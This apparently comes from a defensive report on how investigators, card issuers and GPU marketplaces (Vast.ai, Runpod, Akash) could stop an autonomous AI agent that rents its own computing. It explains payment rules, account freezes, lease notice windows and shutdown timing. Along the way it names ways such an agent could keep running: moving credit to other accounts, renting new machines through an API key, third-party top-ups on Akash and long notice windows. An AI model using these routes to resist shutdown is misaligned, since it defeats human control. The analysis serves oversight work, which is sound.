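Blocking a card stops future payments but doesn't undo earlier ones. Suppose an agent's operator uses a prepaid card to buy 100 dollars of credit from a GPU seller, and the agent rents one GPU at 2 dollars an hour. If the issuer blocks the card an hour later, the machine can run for another 49 hours. With a cloud that bills monthly, it could run for weeks. An investigator who knows where the machine runs would therefore normally go to the seller first. The card issuer is more useful when the investigator knows the card but not the seller, because its records show which merchants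 the holder has paid.

With automatic reloading, the agent needs the card to work every few hours or days. Blocking the card therefore ends the service soon after the next charge fails, unless the account has another card on file.

### American identity rules

The 2011 rule took effect on 27 September, and FinCEN gave providers until 29 January 2012 to register. The rule replaced the term "stored value" with "prepaid access", which means access to funds paid in advance through an electronic device or vehicle, such as a card, a code or a personal identification number. A code emailed to a customer therefore counts as prepaid access, just as a plastic card does.

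Providers and sellers that the rule covers must verify the identity of anyone who obtains prepaid access under a programme and record their name, date of birth, address and identification number. The provider must keep this information for five years after the card's last use. It must also keep, for five years, the transaction records needed to reconstruct activations, loads, purchases, withdrawals and transfers. Providers and sellers must both report suspicious transactions to the Treasury.

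The duties depend heavily on which products count as a programme. Closed-loop cards don't count if no more than 2,000 dollars can be on a card on any day. Other cards don't count if they hold at most 1,000 dollars and nobody can load, use or withdraw more than that in a day, unless the holder can use the card abroad, transfer value to another user, or add money through anything other than a bank or similar institution. Cards that carry only government benefits are exempt even if they allow these things, but cards for wages are exempt only if they allow none of them.

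FinCEN first proposed a narrower exemption for closed-loop cards, which would have excluded cards that could be used internationally or allowed transfers between people. Retailers argued that their cards were a poor tool for laundering money because holders could generally spend them only with one merchant and couldn't turn them back into cash, and because most were worth 500 dollars or less. Furniture shops wanted to use larger cards for refunds. Police and other enforcement agencies warned that criminals could still use cards in very large amounts to move value by buying goods, particularly consumer electronics and technology hardware. FinCEN settled on a limit of 2,000 dollars and dropped the other restrictions.

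Separately, a shop that sells more than $10,000 of prepaid access to one person in a day, including closed-loop cards, counts as a regulated seller unless it has policies reasonably adapted to prevent such sales. FinCEN estimated that the rule would affect 70,000 sellers and that more than 99% of them would only need such a policy. It estimated that there were 700 providers.

This rule doesn't cover banks because FinCEN doesn't classify them as money services businesses. Banks have customer-identification and reporting duties under other rules, so when a bank is involved in a card programme, the duties come from those rules instead.

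An issuer can block even an exempt card, so the identity rules mainly shorten D, the time needed to find a person. If a covered card has paid for an agent's computing, an investigator can ask the provider for a name and five years of transactions. If the card is exempt, the investigator may have only a number, a shop and a time of sale. FinCEN accepted this limitation to leave ordinary gift cards alone. It based the exemptions on the risk of money laundering in 2011, before software that rents its own machines was a concern.

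### European identity rules

The European Union has set much lower limits. *Directive (EU) 2018/843* (2018) was partly a response to terrorist attacks, and its preamble describes anonymous prepaid cards as easy to use in financing attacks and logistics. It also recognises that prepaid cards have legitimate uses and help people without bank accounts, so the directive tightened the exemption instead of banning the cards.

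The conditions stand together in Article 12 of the EU's anti-money-laundering directive, in the chapter on *Customer Due Diligence*, the legal term for checking who customers are and what they are doing. A member state may let issuers of electronic money skip certain checks if all of these hold:

- The holder can't reload the card, or can pay no more than 150 euros a month with it and only in that member state.
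- The card never holds more than 150 euros.
- The holder can use it only to buy goods or services.
- Nobody can fund it with anonymous electronic money.
- The issuer monitors transactions well enough to detect unusual or suspicious ones.

The exemption doesn't cover remote payments, such as those made over the internet, of more than 50 euros, or cash redemptions above the same amount. The limit on remote payments matters more for computing, which customers almost always buy online. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, and counting a euro as a dollar for simplicity, 50 euros pays for about 25 hours on one GPU or three hours on eight. The limits apply to a card or a payment, not to a person's total spending, which is one reason the exemption also depends on the issuer's monitoring.

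Under the same article, banks that handle payments for merchants may accept anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU only if those cards meet equivalent requirements, and member states may refuse anonymous cards altogether. According to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2018/843*, member states had to put the directive into national law by 10 January 2020.

On 10 July 2027 the European Union's Regulation 2024/1624 replaces this exemption with a new one. A regulation is directly binding in every member state, so the rules will vary less between countries. The limit on a card stays at 150 euros, but no exempt card can be reloadable, even with a monthly cap. The holder can buy only goods or services that the issuer provides, or those within "a network of service providers", and the card can't be linked to a payment account or exchanged for cash or crypto-assets. The issuer still has to monitor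 transactions. These conditions fit a closed-loop gift card well. They seem to leave less room for an anonymous card that works across a whole payment network, although the phrase "network of service providers" is ambiguous. Supervisors can grant the exemption in full, in part or not at all.

| Rule | In force | Largest exempt balance | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, closed-loop cards | From 27 September 2011 | 2,000 dollars | Usable only with a defined merchant or group of locations |
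| United States, other cards | From 27 September 2011 | 1,000 dollars | Daily limit of 1,000 dollars; no use abroad, no transfers between users, no loading outside banks |
| EU, Directive 2018/843 | In national law by 10 January 2020 | 150 euros | No more than 50 euros per remote payment; issuer monitors transactions |
| EU, Regulation 2024/1624 | From 10 July 2027 | 150 euros | Not reloadable; goods or services from the issuer or a network of providers; no exchange for cash or crypto |

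The 2024 regulation also makes an incomplete identity check a ground for cancellation, because a company that can't carry out the required checks must refuse the transaction and end its relationship with the customer. Suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing triggers the checks "regardless of any derogation, exemption or threshold", so an issuer can't rely on the 150-euro exemption once it is suspicious. An issuer may still have to act without a name at first, because in low-risk cases the regulation lets companies verify a customer's identity up to 60 days after the relationship begins. They must manage the risk in the meantime, for instance by limiting transactions. These duties apply to issuers and other financial firms, but not to a cloud company that accepts the card.

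### The Wirecard freeze

In June 2020 the British regulator halted the operations of Wirecard Card Solutions, the UK subsidiary of the German payments company Wirecard AG. The subsidiary issued electronic money on prepaid cards for other companies' brands. The brands and apps affected included Curve, FairFX, Pockit, Dozens and U (Horne, 2020, *Wirecard customers get access to money after collapse*). The parent company had filed for insolvency after its former chief executive, Markus Braun, was arrested, accused of inflating its finances (ATM Marketplace, 2020, *FCA lifts restrictions off Wirecard accounts*).

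The dates come from *Wirecard can resume regulated activity* (2020), a statement by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervised the British company but not its parent. On Friday 26 June the FCA ordered the company not to dispose of any assets or funds, to stop all regulated activity, and to post a notice of these restrictions on its website. On Monday 29 June the FCA gave written consent for the company to resume issuing electronic money and providing payment services, and the restriction ended at 00.01 on Tuesday 30 June. The ban therefore lasted between three and four days.

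The FCA acted to protect cardholders' money, which the company had to hold in separate bank accounts, but its order also stopped cardholders from withdrawing or spending that money. They had done nothing wrong, and the FCA didn't need to examine any of their accounts. FMA's *Wirecard Card Solutions Limited*, a notice from the Austrian financial regulator, gives the legal basis as regulation 11(1) of the UK's Electronic Money Regulations 2011, which concerns the firm's authorisation, not its customers. The FCA describes requirements on a licence that stayed in place, although Horne reports that the FCA revoked it. Because the licence stayed in place, the order could be reversed over a weekend.

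Brands such as Pockit had the app and the customer relationship, but they couldn't help their customers because their cards depended on Wirecard being allowed to make payments. The cards also needed Visa's authorisation. Visa's *Statement on Wirecard Card Solutions Ltd* (2020), first published on 26 June, confirms that Visa resumed authorising Wirecard Card Solutions' payments on 30 June. Service still didn't return everywhere at once. FinTech Futures' *FCA lifts restrictions on Wirecard Card Solutions* reported that Wirecard Card Solutions had warned of a possible delay before all card programmes were fully working.

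Horne writes that thousands of people couldn't reach their money, while ATM Marketplace, citing the BBC, reports that the order froze millions of banking apps and card accounts. The figures may differ because many accounts were empty or unused that weekend. The FCA's statements give no number. Some people relied on the cards for basic income. DWP (2020), the government department that pays benefits, confirmed afterwards that it would continue to pay into accounts linked to Wirecard, such as Pockit's. The FCA worked over the weekend with that department, the Treasury and the Home Office to help people in financial distress.

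An agent paying for computing with one of these cards might not have been affected. Suppose its operator had 200 dollars of credit with a GPU seller when the order took effect, and a Wirecard card saved for automatic refills. One GPU at 2 dollars an hour would have run for 100 hours, longer than the whole freeze. Eight GPUs would have used up the credit in 12.5 hours, and the refill would have failed. The machines would have shut down the next day if the seller stopped service at a zero balance and the account had no other card. The order cancelled the means of payment but not existing credit, so its effect on each tenant depended on how much credit the tenant already had with a seller.

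An order against an issuer doesn't require identifying individual cardholders, so D is zero for every tenant who uses its cards. But to reach one agent this way, a regulator would have to cut off everyone else with a card from that issuer. The Wirecard order lasted less than four days, even though its purpose was to protect customers' own money. If the FCA or police had known a single card's number, the issuer could have blocked only that card.

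Cardholders kept their claim to the money throughout, but it had less protection than a bank deposit. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which compensates British customers when a bank fails, doesn't cover electronic money. If the company had failed, cardholders would have depended on the separate accounts holding all their money. The FCA continued to restrict where the company could hold customers' money and its transfers of its own assets.

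The company closed more slowly and in a more orderly way. On 28 August 2020 it announced that it intended to wind down its regulated business and would continue to trade while it made other arrangements with its card providers, according to the FCA's *Wirecard has announced that it is winding-down its business*.

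## Vast.ai: a GPU marketplace run by one company

A tenant at Vast.ai depends on two parties, whereas Wirecard's cardholders depended on one company both to hold their money and to approve each payment. Vast.ai Inc. keeps the accounts, runs the search page and takes the money, while independent hosts own the machines and set the prices. Either can stop the tenant's program without asking the other.

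### How a rental works

The company has operated since 2018, according to *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)*, its own directory of services. Its hosts range from hobbyists to large data centres, and they list more than 10,000 offers. A new host opens an account separate from any tenant account, accepts a hosting agreement, installs Vast.ai's software on the machine and publishes an offer. The offer includes prices for GPUs, storage and data traffic, the minimum number of GPUs a tenant can rent, and an end date.

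A tenant who accepts an offer gets a rental contract that fixes the price, the hardware and the end date. The host can later raise the price or withdraw the offer, but this affects only new tenants. Suppose a host lists a machine with eight GPUs until the end of March, and one tenant rents four of them. The host then offers the other four at a higher price until the end of June, and a second tenant takes them. The host is now renting out GPUs on the same machine at two prices and has to keep it online until the end of June.

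Tenants usually receive a container, a walled-off environment that shares the host's operating system. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, found that Vast.ai is built almost entirely around containers. Because the host installed the operating system, they can end a container with a command.

Vast.ai offers three types of rental:

| | On-demand | Reserved | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|---|
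| Price | Fixed by the host | On-demand price less a discount for prepaying | The tenant's own bid |
| Where the money sits | Account balance | Credit locked to one instance | Account balance |
| Can another customer displace the tenant? | No | No | Yes, by bidding more or renting on demand |
| After displacement | Does not arise | Does not arise | Vast.ai keeps the data and resumes the instance when its priority returns |

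On-demand instances can run only until the rental's end date, although *Rental Types*, a page of the company's documentation, describes them as running for as long as the tenant wants. The host sets a maximum duration, which appears on the offer, according to a company blog post, *On Demand vs Interruptible Rental Types* (2023). When the contract ends, the host may extend the rental or stop the instance, according to *Instance Types*. An expired instance can't restart, and Vast.ai may delete it after 48 hours.

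A reserved instance starts as an on-demand instance. The tenant then prepays for a longer period and receives a discount of up to 50%. At $2 an hour, a machine costs $4,320 for 90 days. With an illustrative discount of 30%, the tenant pays $3,024 and can't use that credit on any other machine. Tenants who cancel early receive only a partial refund, so a reserved tenant has more to lose than an on-demand tenant if the host disappears.

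Customers who rent interruptible instances can lose their GPUs to another customer, even if no one has complained about the renter. This pauses the instance rather than cancelling it, and the instance resumes when the other customer leaves. The risk of interruption is why these rentals often cost less than half the on-demand price.

The end date adds a second way for a service to lapse. If E is the time left until the rental contract ends, the running time becomes

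T = the smallest of B / p, E and D + A.

Suppose a tenant with $5,000 rents one GPU at $2 an hour. If the contract ends after 30 days and the host doesn't extend it, the instance stops after the tenant has spent $1,440. If the tenant rents eight GPUs at the same rate, the money runs out before the contract ends.

The tenant with one GPU still has 3,560 dollars, however, and can rent from another host, as can software. *Vast.ai Documentation*, an index of the company's pages and programming interface, lists commands for searching offers, creating an instance and copying data between instances. An agent whose key allows these actions may continue on another machine after any single contract ends. The operator can choose a key's permissions when creating it, so an agent whose key doesn't allow new rentals would stop when its machine does.

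### What the host can cancel

Hosts commit to providing the advertised hardware, keeping it for the tenant's use, isolating the tenant's data and staying online until every contract on the machine has ended. Vast.ai tells them to plan for 100% uptime and to disable automatic updates, which might interrupt a tenant's work. Hosts should do maintenance when nobody is renting. If the work can't wait, they can schedule a maintenance window, and Vast.ai warns the tenants to save their work.

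When a host breaks this commitment, Vast.ai lowers the machine's reliability score. The score falls if the machine loses its connection or restarts during a rental, but falls less if the host scheduled the interruption. Machines with lower earnings also lose less for time offline. Vast.ai advises tenants with long jobs to check the score, so a host who switches machines off will probably attract fewer of these tenants. A lower score alone doesn't remove a machine's "verified" label, but an unresolved error does.

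These penalties affect future income but don't prevent the host from acting. A host who receives a police request, or believes a tenant is attacking other computers, can disconnect the machine in a minute and accept a lower score.

Hosts have difficulty knowing when to do this. The promise to isolate data limits how closely they may look at a tenant's work, and they have no established way to message tenants. But a host would probably hear about an attack from a rented machine before the company does. Tenants connect through ports on the host's own router, so the victim would probably trace the attack to the host's internet connection first. The host can unplug the machine but may not know who rented it.

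Unplugging the machine would also stop both tenants in the example above, even if the host wanted to stop only one. A tenant loses access to any files on the host's disk until the machine is back online, but can spend their whole remaining balance elsewhere, since Vast.ai doesn't charge for GPU time or storage while an instance is offline.

### What the company can cancel

Vast.ai can act on a tenant's account, and so on everything the tenant rents with it. It automatically stops instances when the balance reaches zero, which shows that it can halt them remotely without the tenant's cooperation. It does this through the host's machine. When a tenant asks for a reboot, for example, Vast.ai's system runs the commands that stop and restart the container on that machine.

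Vast.ai's control of the hardware depends on the host keeping the company's software running. In principle, a host could disconnect the software and leave the container running. The host would then lose the rental income unless the tenant paid privately, so most hosts have no reason to do it. Vast.ai's control of the balance doesn't depend on the host. On Akash, whose leases are on a blockchain, no single company has this kind of control.

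Vast.ai's terms of service govern when the company can suspend a tenant who still has money. The company's directory describes the terms as covering acceptable use, billing and the legal framework. The billing rules don't list grounds for suspending a funded tenant or promise advance notice. *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives some idea of what the company looks for, since it allows Vast.ai to use personal information to detect fraud and other crime, enforce its terms, and find people who use several accounts or aliases.

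Vast.ai is also easy for American authorities to reach. A company representative wrote in *Vast.ai*, a thread on the forum of the education site fast.ai, that Vast.ai Inc. is a Delaware corporation with a US business bank account. Its privacy policy says it may disclose personal information in response to a subpoena, a court order or "a request for cooperation from a law enforcement or other government ...". An American investigator can therefore ask the company about a tenant whose machine is in another country without having to find the host.

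Freezing one account may not be enough, because Vast.ai, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, lets users send credit to each other. The sender needs only the recipient's email address, can make the transfer through the website or the API, and can't reverse it. If a tenant moves $3,000 of a $3,500 balance to a second account an hour before a freeze, the company freezes only $500. It has a good chance of finding the rest, because its billing history includes transfers and it has the power to look for users with several accounts, but somebody has to check before the money is spent.

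When tenants work as a team, the owner can remove a member, which revokes that member's team keys. An operator who gives an agent a team key can therefore revoke the key without closing the account. Only the owner can move credit from the team back to a personal account.

### When the balance reaches zero

The balance updates every few seconds, so Vast automatically stops an instance almost as soon as the money runs out. It then detaches the instance from its GPUs, but the tenant can still copy files off the machine. Storage charges continue and push the balance below zero.

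If the tenant has saved a card, Vast.ai charges it periodically to cover the debt, keeps those files and lets the tenant resume the instance later. Otherwise, it destroys the instance and its data. The overdraft for accounts with a spending history delays this deletion but doesn't provide more GPU time. Its size depends on their average daily spending.

Under the more lenient January 2025 version of the rule, Vast stopped instances when the balance reached zero but didn't automatically destroy them. Older accounts could also ask for a "debit mode" that let the balance go negative without an immediate stop. By June 2026, Vast had added deletion for tenants without a card, and debit mode no longer appeared in the billing rules.

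Vast.ai recommends that even tenants who pay with cryptocurrency save a card as a backup. Doing so protects the tenant's data, but also links the account to a card issuer that knows more about its customer.

Autobilling, Vast.ai's automatic refill, gives a tenant more time if a card is blocked. Vast.ai advises setting the refill threshold at about a day's or a week's spending, with a warning email at about 75% of that amount. Suppose an agent spends $48 a day and its operator sets the threshold at a week's spending, $336. If the issuer blocks the card just before a refill, the agent still has seven days of service. The warning email goes out when the balance reaches $252, leaving the operator a little over five days to find another way to pay. Blocking the card would therefore take a week to stop the agent, whereas locking the Vast.ai account would take effect as soon as the company acted.

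### The refund rule

Vast.ai states its refund rule in two ways that seem to conflict. Under one, customers can get refunds of unspent credit in most cases, but not if they bought it through Coinbase Commerce, a payment service that doesn't support refunds. Under the other, customers who paid by card can get refunds, but any credit bought with cryptocurrency is non-refundable.

The two passages already differed in January 2025, when Vast.ai accepted two cryptocurrency services, Coinbase and Crypto.com. By June 2026 BitPay had replaced Coinbase, and the company had marked the Coinbase exception as a legacy rule.

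The two passages are compatible if "most cases" means card purchases, which is the most cautious interpretation. A customer who paid through BitPay or Crypto.com should then expect a refusal, although the first passage gives them some grounds to dispute it. The company could remove the doubt by rewriting one sentence.

Vast.ai can stop a machine equally quickly however the tenant paid. Suppose two tenants each have 400 dollars of credit left, and one paid by card and the other through BitPay. If the company locks both accounts at the same time, both tenants lose their machines together. The card payer can ask for the 400 dollars back, but the BitPay payer will probably lose the money. Neither can insist on using up the credit first, because the refund rule gives no right to continued service.

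If nobody intervenes, a refusal to refund may still make a machine run longer, because a tenant who can't get the money back has a reason to leave it on until the balance reaches zero. A card customer who finishes early can stop the machine and claim a refund of the remaining balance.

### What the company knows about tenants and hosts

According to the *Privacy Policy*, users may supply a name, postal address, email address, telephone number and, if they buy something, payment details. The company may also ask for a date of birth and other demographic information. Users don't have to provide any of this, but Vast.ai may withhold some features from those who refuse. The company may review what users supply for accuracy, but the policy doesn't require it to, whereas a KYC rule would.

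The company also records technical data, including IP addresses, and its API can return the history of addresses a user has connected from. These records can link two accounts even when they use false names.

If a tenant paid by card, another company may hold the most reliable record of their identity. Vast.ai's privacy policy lists card numbers among the information it may collect, but its billing rules say that card numbers go directly to Stripe, a payment processor, and that Vast.ai doesn't see or store them. An investigator might therefore have to go from Vast.ai to Stripe and then to the card's issuer to find a name, and each request adds to D. Vast.ai can lock the account in the meantime without knowing the tenant's name.

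The word "verified" on an offer refers to the machine, not the host's identity. *Understanding Verification* describes an automated process, with no manual review, that considers a machine's health and performance as well as supply and demand. According to *Verification Stages*, a machine can fail because of a worn-out drive or because its owner left password logins enabled. Data centres that want special status need a minimum number of servers and a certificate from an outside body, such as one for ISO 27001, an information security standard. That certificate comes closer to establishing who runs the machines, but hobbyists don't need one.

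Tenants learn even less about hosts. SemiAnalysis complains that Vast.ai generally shows where a machine is but not which company operates it. Tenants and hosts can therefore deal with each other without knowing who the other is, and Vast.ai is usually the only party with records on both.

### Runpod's terms

The GPU cloud Runpod has a much broader termination clause than AWS. ConductAtlas (2026) reproduces Runpod's terms dated 24 March 2026, which let the company end a customer's access "at any time without cause upon notice to you". The clause sets no waiting period like AWS's 30 days, so Runpod could give notice and cancel on the same day.

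Runpod can terminate without cause, so it doesn't have to prove a breach to remove a customer, and the grounds for suspension matter less. They could still matter to a customer who wants to come back or recover the unspent balance. ConductAtlas' *Service Termination and Suspension* describes Runpod's power to suspend accounts only in general terms, without the grounds, and advises customers with prepaid credit to check what happens to it on termination. ConductAtlas counts provisions of this type at 263 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

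Runpod's terms also ban customers from registering again after a termination, according to ConductAtlas's copy from September 2026. The ban addresses a weakness that Vast.ai shares, because a tenant who loses one account can try to open another. To enforce it, the company must recognise the same person behind a new email address, which may be hard if they also use a different card.

Customers probably can't recover much if they think Runpod acted unfairly. ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service* (2026) lists a provision labeled "Aggregate Liability Cap Six Months or $100". If the label is accurate, a customer who loses a large project to a sudden termination could claim only a small sum.

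## Akash: a GPU marketplace whose leases are recorded on a blockchain

Runpod and Vast.ai can cut off a customer because each company keeps the accounts of its own marketplace. On Akash, independent hosts (which Akash calls providers) also rent machines to strangers, but no single company keeps the record of who rents what. Instead, a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, records each lease, holds the tenant's deposit and pays the host. It identifies the tenant by a wallet address.

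### From order to running program

To rent computing power, a tenant writes a file listing the containers to run, the processors, memory and GPUs they need, and the highest price the tenant will pay. The tenant submits this request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. ACT is a credit pegged to the US dollar and backed by AKT, the network's own token. A software upgrade planned for March 2026 introduced ACT, according to *Prop 318* (2026), as reproduced on the site Polkachu. Tenants get ACT by destroying ("burning") AKT or by paying with a card in Console, Akash's web interface.

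The request, which Akash calls a deployment, opens an order that hosts can bid on for about five minutes. Their software bids automatically, and no bid may exceed the tenant's maximum. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* describes this as a reverse auction, because the sellers compete and the buyer chooses. Each bid requires a deposit, initially 0.5 AKT, which the host gets back when the bid closes. Once the tenant accepts a bid, it becomes a lease at a fixed price.

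The tenant then sends the full instructions, called the manifest, directly to the host over an encrypted connection, and only at this point does the host learn what it will run. The containers typically start within a minute. The blockchain stores only a hash of the manifest, a short fingerprint that can be used to check whether a copy has changed. Anyone can look up which address rents from which host and at what price, but not the program itself. An investigator who knows a tenant's wallet address can find its hosts without asking a company for records, which isn't possible on Vast.ai. The ledger doesn't include the name of the person behind the address.

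A tenant may struggle to find a host at all. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Akash Network*, a page of SemiAnalysis' review of GPU clouds, counted a "supposed" 64 active hosts. They requested an H200, a recent Nvidia chip, then older consumer chips and AMD's MI100, and waited hours without getting a machine. This was one attempt by one team, but it suggests that a tenant who loses a host may have trouble replacing it. Akash Network is more optimistic on its own blog, where it reports that compute spending reached an all-time high of $5 million in early 2026.

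### Payment block by block

The blockchain adds a block about every six seconds, or 600 an hour, and each lease is priced per block. A host that bids 0.01 ACT per block earns 6 ACT an hour, or 144 a day. At 2 dollars an hour, the minimum deposit of 5 ACT lasts two and a half hours.

One of Akash's worked examples misplaces a decimal point. It prices a lease at 0.0085 ACT per block but deducts 0.00085, so 5 ACT appears to last more than eight hours. At the stated price, it would last just under an hour.

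A transfer for every block would slow the network down, so the ledger calculates what a tenant owes only when something triggers a "settlement", such as a withdrawal by the host. According to Akash Network's escrow documentation, the host is paid for every block since the last settlement if the tenant's balance covers them. If it doesn't, the host receives whatever is left, and the ledger marks the account as overdrawn. For example, a balance of 10 ACT covers 1,000 blocks at 0.01 ACT per block. If the next settlement comes after 1,100 blocks, the host receives 10 ACT and is not paid for the last 100 blocks, or ten minutes of work. Hosts therefore have a reason to settle often when a balance is low.

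When the escrow is empty, the lease changes to a state called "insufficient funds" and the containers stop. The tenant can't restart that lease and has to create a new deployment. Akash sends no warning of a low balance, so an unattended agent could stop without its operator noticing. To avoid this, Akash recommends depositing enough to cover 30 to 90 days for services that should run indefinitely. Until a deposit of that size runs out, only an active cancellation can stop the program.

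The service may also continue after the operator stops paying. Since an upgrade in October 2025, any funded account can pay into a deployment's escrow, according to Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 14*. This lets grant programmes and companies sponsor computing without controlling the program, and it means a deployment lapses only if nobody pays for it.

### Who can end a lease

| Lease state | Who causes it | What happens to the program and the money |
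|---|---|---|
| Active | The tenant, by accepting a bid | The host runs the program and earns the price of each block |
| Reclaiming | The host, by starting a notice window agreed in advance | The host should keep the program running and still earns the full price |
| Insufficient funds | Nobody has to act, because the escrow is empty | The program stops and the tenant has no balance left |
| Closed | The tenant at any time, or the host, subject to any notice window | The program stops and payment ends |

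A tenant who wants to stop a program should close the whole deployment. Closing only the lease automatically opens a new order for the same resources, and hosts can bid on it. The program doesn't resume until the tenant accepts a bid and sends the manifest, but an agent with the wallet's key could do both. Closing the deployment also returns the unspent ACT, which the tenant can burn to get AKT back at the current price. The tenant doesn't depend on a seller's refund policy, unlike a Vast.ai customer who paid with cryptocurrency.

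A host ends a lease by closing the bid that created it. Akash Network's *Lease Management* explains that the host signs the transaction with its own key, identifies the tenant's address and the deployment, and gives one of four reason codes: an unstable program or environment, planned decommissioning, a manifest that never arrived, or an unspecified reason. There is no code for abuse or a court order, so a host that removes a tenant for attacking other computers would probably choose "unspecified". If the lease has no notice window, the host can end it without grounds or warning.

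Closing the bid also closes the order and pauses the group, the set of resources the order was for, but leaves the deployment open. Akash's guide to the life of a deployment says the unused escrow returns to the tenant at this point, but Akash Network's *Provider FAQ and Guide*, which seems to be older, says the host has no right to close the deployment and the tenant must do so to recover the deposit. The specification of the notice window supports the FAQ, because it describes the group as paused until the tenant reopens bidding. The tenant therefore probably needs to sign one more transaction, from any computer with the key. If the only copy of the key was on the machine the host has just closed, the money stays in escrow.

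Hosts can also retrieve a tenant's manifest and block specific container images, the packaged programs that tenants ask hosts to run, according to Akash Network's *Operations*. A host can limit its bids to a list of approved wallets, according to Akash Network's *Reserved Instances*, though the same list applies to all its machines. Approving wallets in advance gives a host more control over its tenants than blocking images, because the host sees the image only after the lease has begun.

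Akash tells hosts to compare their active leases with the programs on their machines, because a lease's containers may remain after the lease closes. A "closed" entry on the blockchain therefore doesn't prove that the program has stopped, and an investigator would need the host to confirm that it has.

### The notice window

Before June 2026, a host that needed to repair a machine could either close the lease without warning or wait for the tenant to leave. AEP-82, a network rule change described in Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, lets the tenant and host agree on a notice window instead, by default between 1 and 720 hours (30 days).

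A tenant can set a minimum window when creating the deployment, and a host can offer a window in its bid. If the tenant requires 24 hours, the blockchain rejects bids that offer no window or only 12 hours. It accepts a bid that offers 72 hours, and the lease then records 72 hours. A host can also offer a window to a tenant who didn't ask for one, and that window binds the host too.

To end such a lease, the host goes through three steps:

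1. It sends a message that starts the window and gives a reason. The lease changes to "reclaiming", and the ledger sets a deadline by clock time.
2. It keeps the program running until the deadline and continues to earn the full price.
3. It closes the bid after the deadline.

The blockchain rejects a host's transaction to close an active lease if the host has not started the window or the deadline has not passed. The tenant can leave at any time, and the window ends early if the tenant closes the deployment or the escrow runs out.

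At 2 dollars an hour, a full 720-hour window costs the tenant 1,440 dollars. The tenant pays this for continued service, not as a penalty, and can avoid most of it by moving quickly. If the balance can't cover the whole window, the balance determines when the program stops:

| Escrow balance when the host gives notice | One GPU at 2 dollars an hour | Eight GPUs at 16 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
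| 500 dollars | 250 hours | 31 hours |
| 1,440 dollars | 720 hours | 90 hours |
| 5,000 dollars | 720 hours, with 3,560 dollars left | 312.5 hours |
| 11,520 dollars | 720 hours, with 10,080 dollars left | 720 hours |

The tenant, or anyone else, can add money during the window, so a low balance at the time of notice doesn't guarantee an early end.

The longest window, 720 hours, matches the 30 days' notice that AWS must give to end an agreement without cause. But AWS can also suspend a customer immediately over a security risk, fraud or liability, while AEP-82 has no such exceptions. A host that has agreed to 720 hours and then discovers that its tenant is attacking a hospital can't close the lease on the ledger for 30 days. Hosts can limit this risk by offering a one-hour window or none. In the formula for running time, A becomes the length of the window for any host that keeps to the rule.

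### Whether anyone can use it yet

The feature is live on Akash's main network. Polkachu's *Prop 328* (2026) reproduces the proposal to include it in version 2.1.0 of the network's software, which Akash expected to activate on 11 June 2026. AEP-82 is marked "final" and gives the same completion date. Polkachu's *Prop 333* (2026) is a later funding request from Overclock Labs, whose core team writes much of the network's software. It describes the notice window as part of that upgrade and attributes about 111 hours of engineering and $20,987 to it.

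However, hosts have little reason to offer a window. According to Akash Network's *Reclamation*, the host software offers none by default. A host that turns the feature on must offer the same window on every bid, and the standard pricing script can't yet charge more for it, even though the host gives up the chance to rent the machine to a better-paying customer. Version 0.1.1 of *akt*, the command-line tool that Akash recommends to hosts, can't send the message that starts the window. A host can't close the lease without that message, so a host with only this tool could enter a lease it has no way to end. Akash advises hosts not to enable the feature unless they have another supported way to send the message. A tenant who insists on a window may therefore receive few bids.

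### Switching the machine off anyway

AEP-82 controls which transactions the blockchain accepts, but the host still controls the machine. During a reclamation window, a host can delete the containers or unplug the machine, and the ledger will still show the lease as reclaiming. Payment also continues, because it accrues with each block whether or not the program is running.

Suppose a host gives 720 hours' notice on a lease at 2 dollars an hour but switches the program off after 24 hours. The tenant notices six hours later and closes the lease, having paid 12 dollars for the time the program was off. The host loses the rent for the remaining 690 hours, which is 1,380 dollars. If another customer will pay 3 dollars an hour for the same period, the host earns 2,070 dollars instead. If nobody notices the shutdown, the tenant pays 1,392 dollars for the time the program is off. This could easily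 happen to an agent whose only copy was on that machine, because it would no longer be running to notice.

AEP-82 sets no fine for this. The host gets its small bid deposit back when the bid closes, and Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* notes that hosts lock up AKT only during active bids and leases, "not as permanent collateral". A host risks its reputation, since Akash advises tenants to check uptime and comments on the chat service Discord before choosing. Vast.ai automatically lowers a machine's reliability score when it goes offline, whereas an Akash tenant has to find out and complain.

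Akash Network's *AEP-86* proposes five levels of trust for hosts. Those at the upper three levels would have to post a bond in AKT that grows with the size of their hardware. A host with eight GPUs, 128 virtual processors, 1,000 gigabytes of memory and 10 terabytes of storage would post 734 AKT at the lowest of these three levels and 2,936 AKT at the highest. Token holders could vote to take some or all of the bond from a host that misrepresents its resources, or from a host at the highest level that breaks its published service promises. Switching off one tenant doesn't clearly qualify unless it breaks such a promise.

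The proposal also measures how often hosts end leases early. If N is the number of leases in a period and H the number that the host ended, the completion rate is

(N − H) / N

and the two highest levels require at least 98%, for hosts with ten or more leases. A host with 100 leases can therefore end two but not three. But the measure counts a lease that the tenant closes as completed, even if the tenant closed it because the host had already unplugged the machine. The host that follows the rules and closes the lease itself may lower its rate, while the host that pulls the plug and waits for the tenant to give up doesn't. Auditors could catch this if tenants complain to them, but the formula won't.

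The bonds are not yet in force. The code for AEP-86 appears in an early test version of the network's software, according to NewReleases' *akash-network/node v3.0.0-a0*. The proposal would also leave enforcement off until token holders vote to turn it on.

This weak enforcement helps anyone trying to stop a harmful agent, because a host that receives a credible complaint or a police request can end the program in minutes, whatever window it agreed to. The window protects a tenant only if the host wants to keep its reputation and has no urgent reason to end the program.

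Confidential computing runs a tenant's program in an encrypted part of the machine that the host can't inspect. Overclock Labs describes it as live on one Akash host. It would make abuse harder for a host to recognise, and so lengthen D, but the host can still switch the machine off.

### Voters and validators

AKT holders vote on changes to the network, including the shortest and longest windows that tenants and hosts can agree to. A vote to reduce the maximum from 720 hours to 24 probably wouldn't shorten the window in an existing lease, because each lease stores its own window when it begins.

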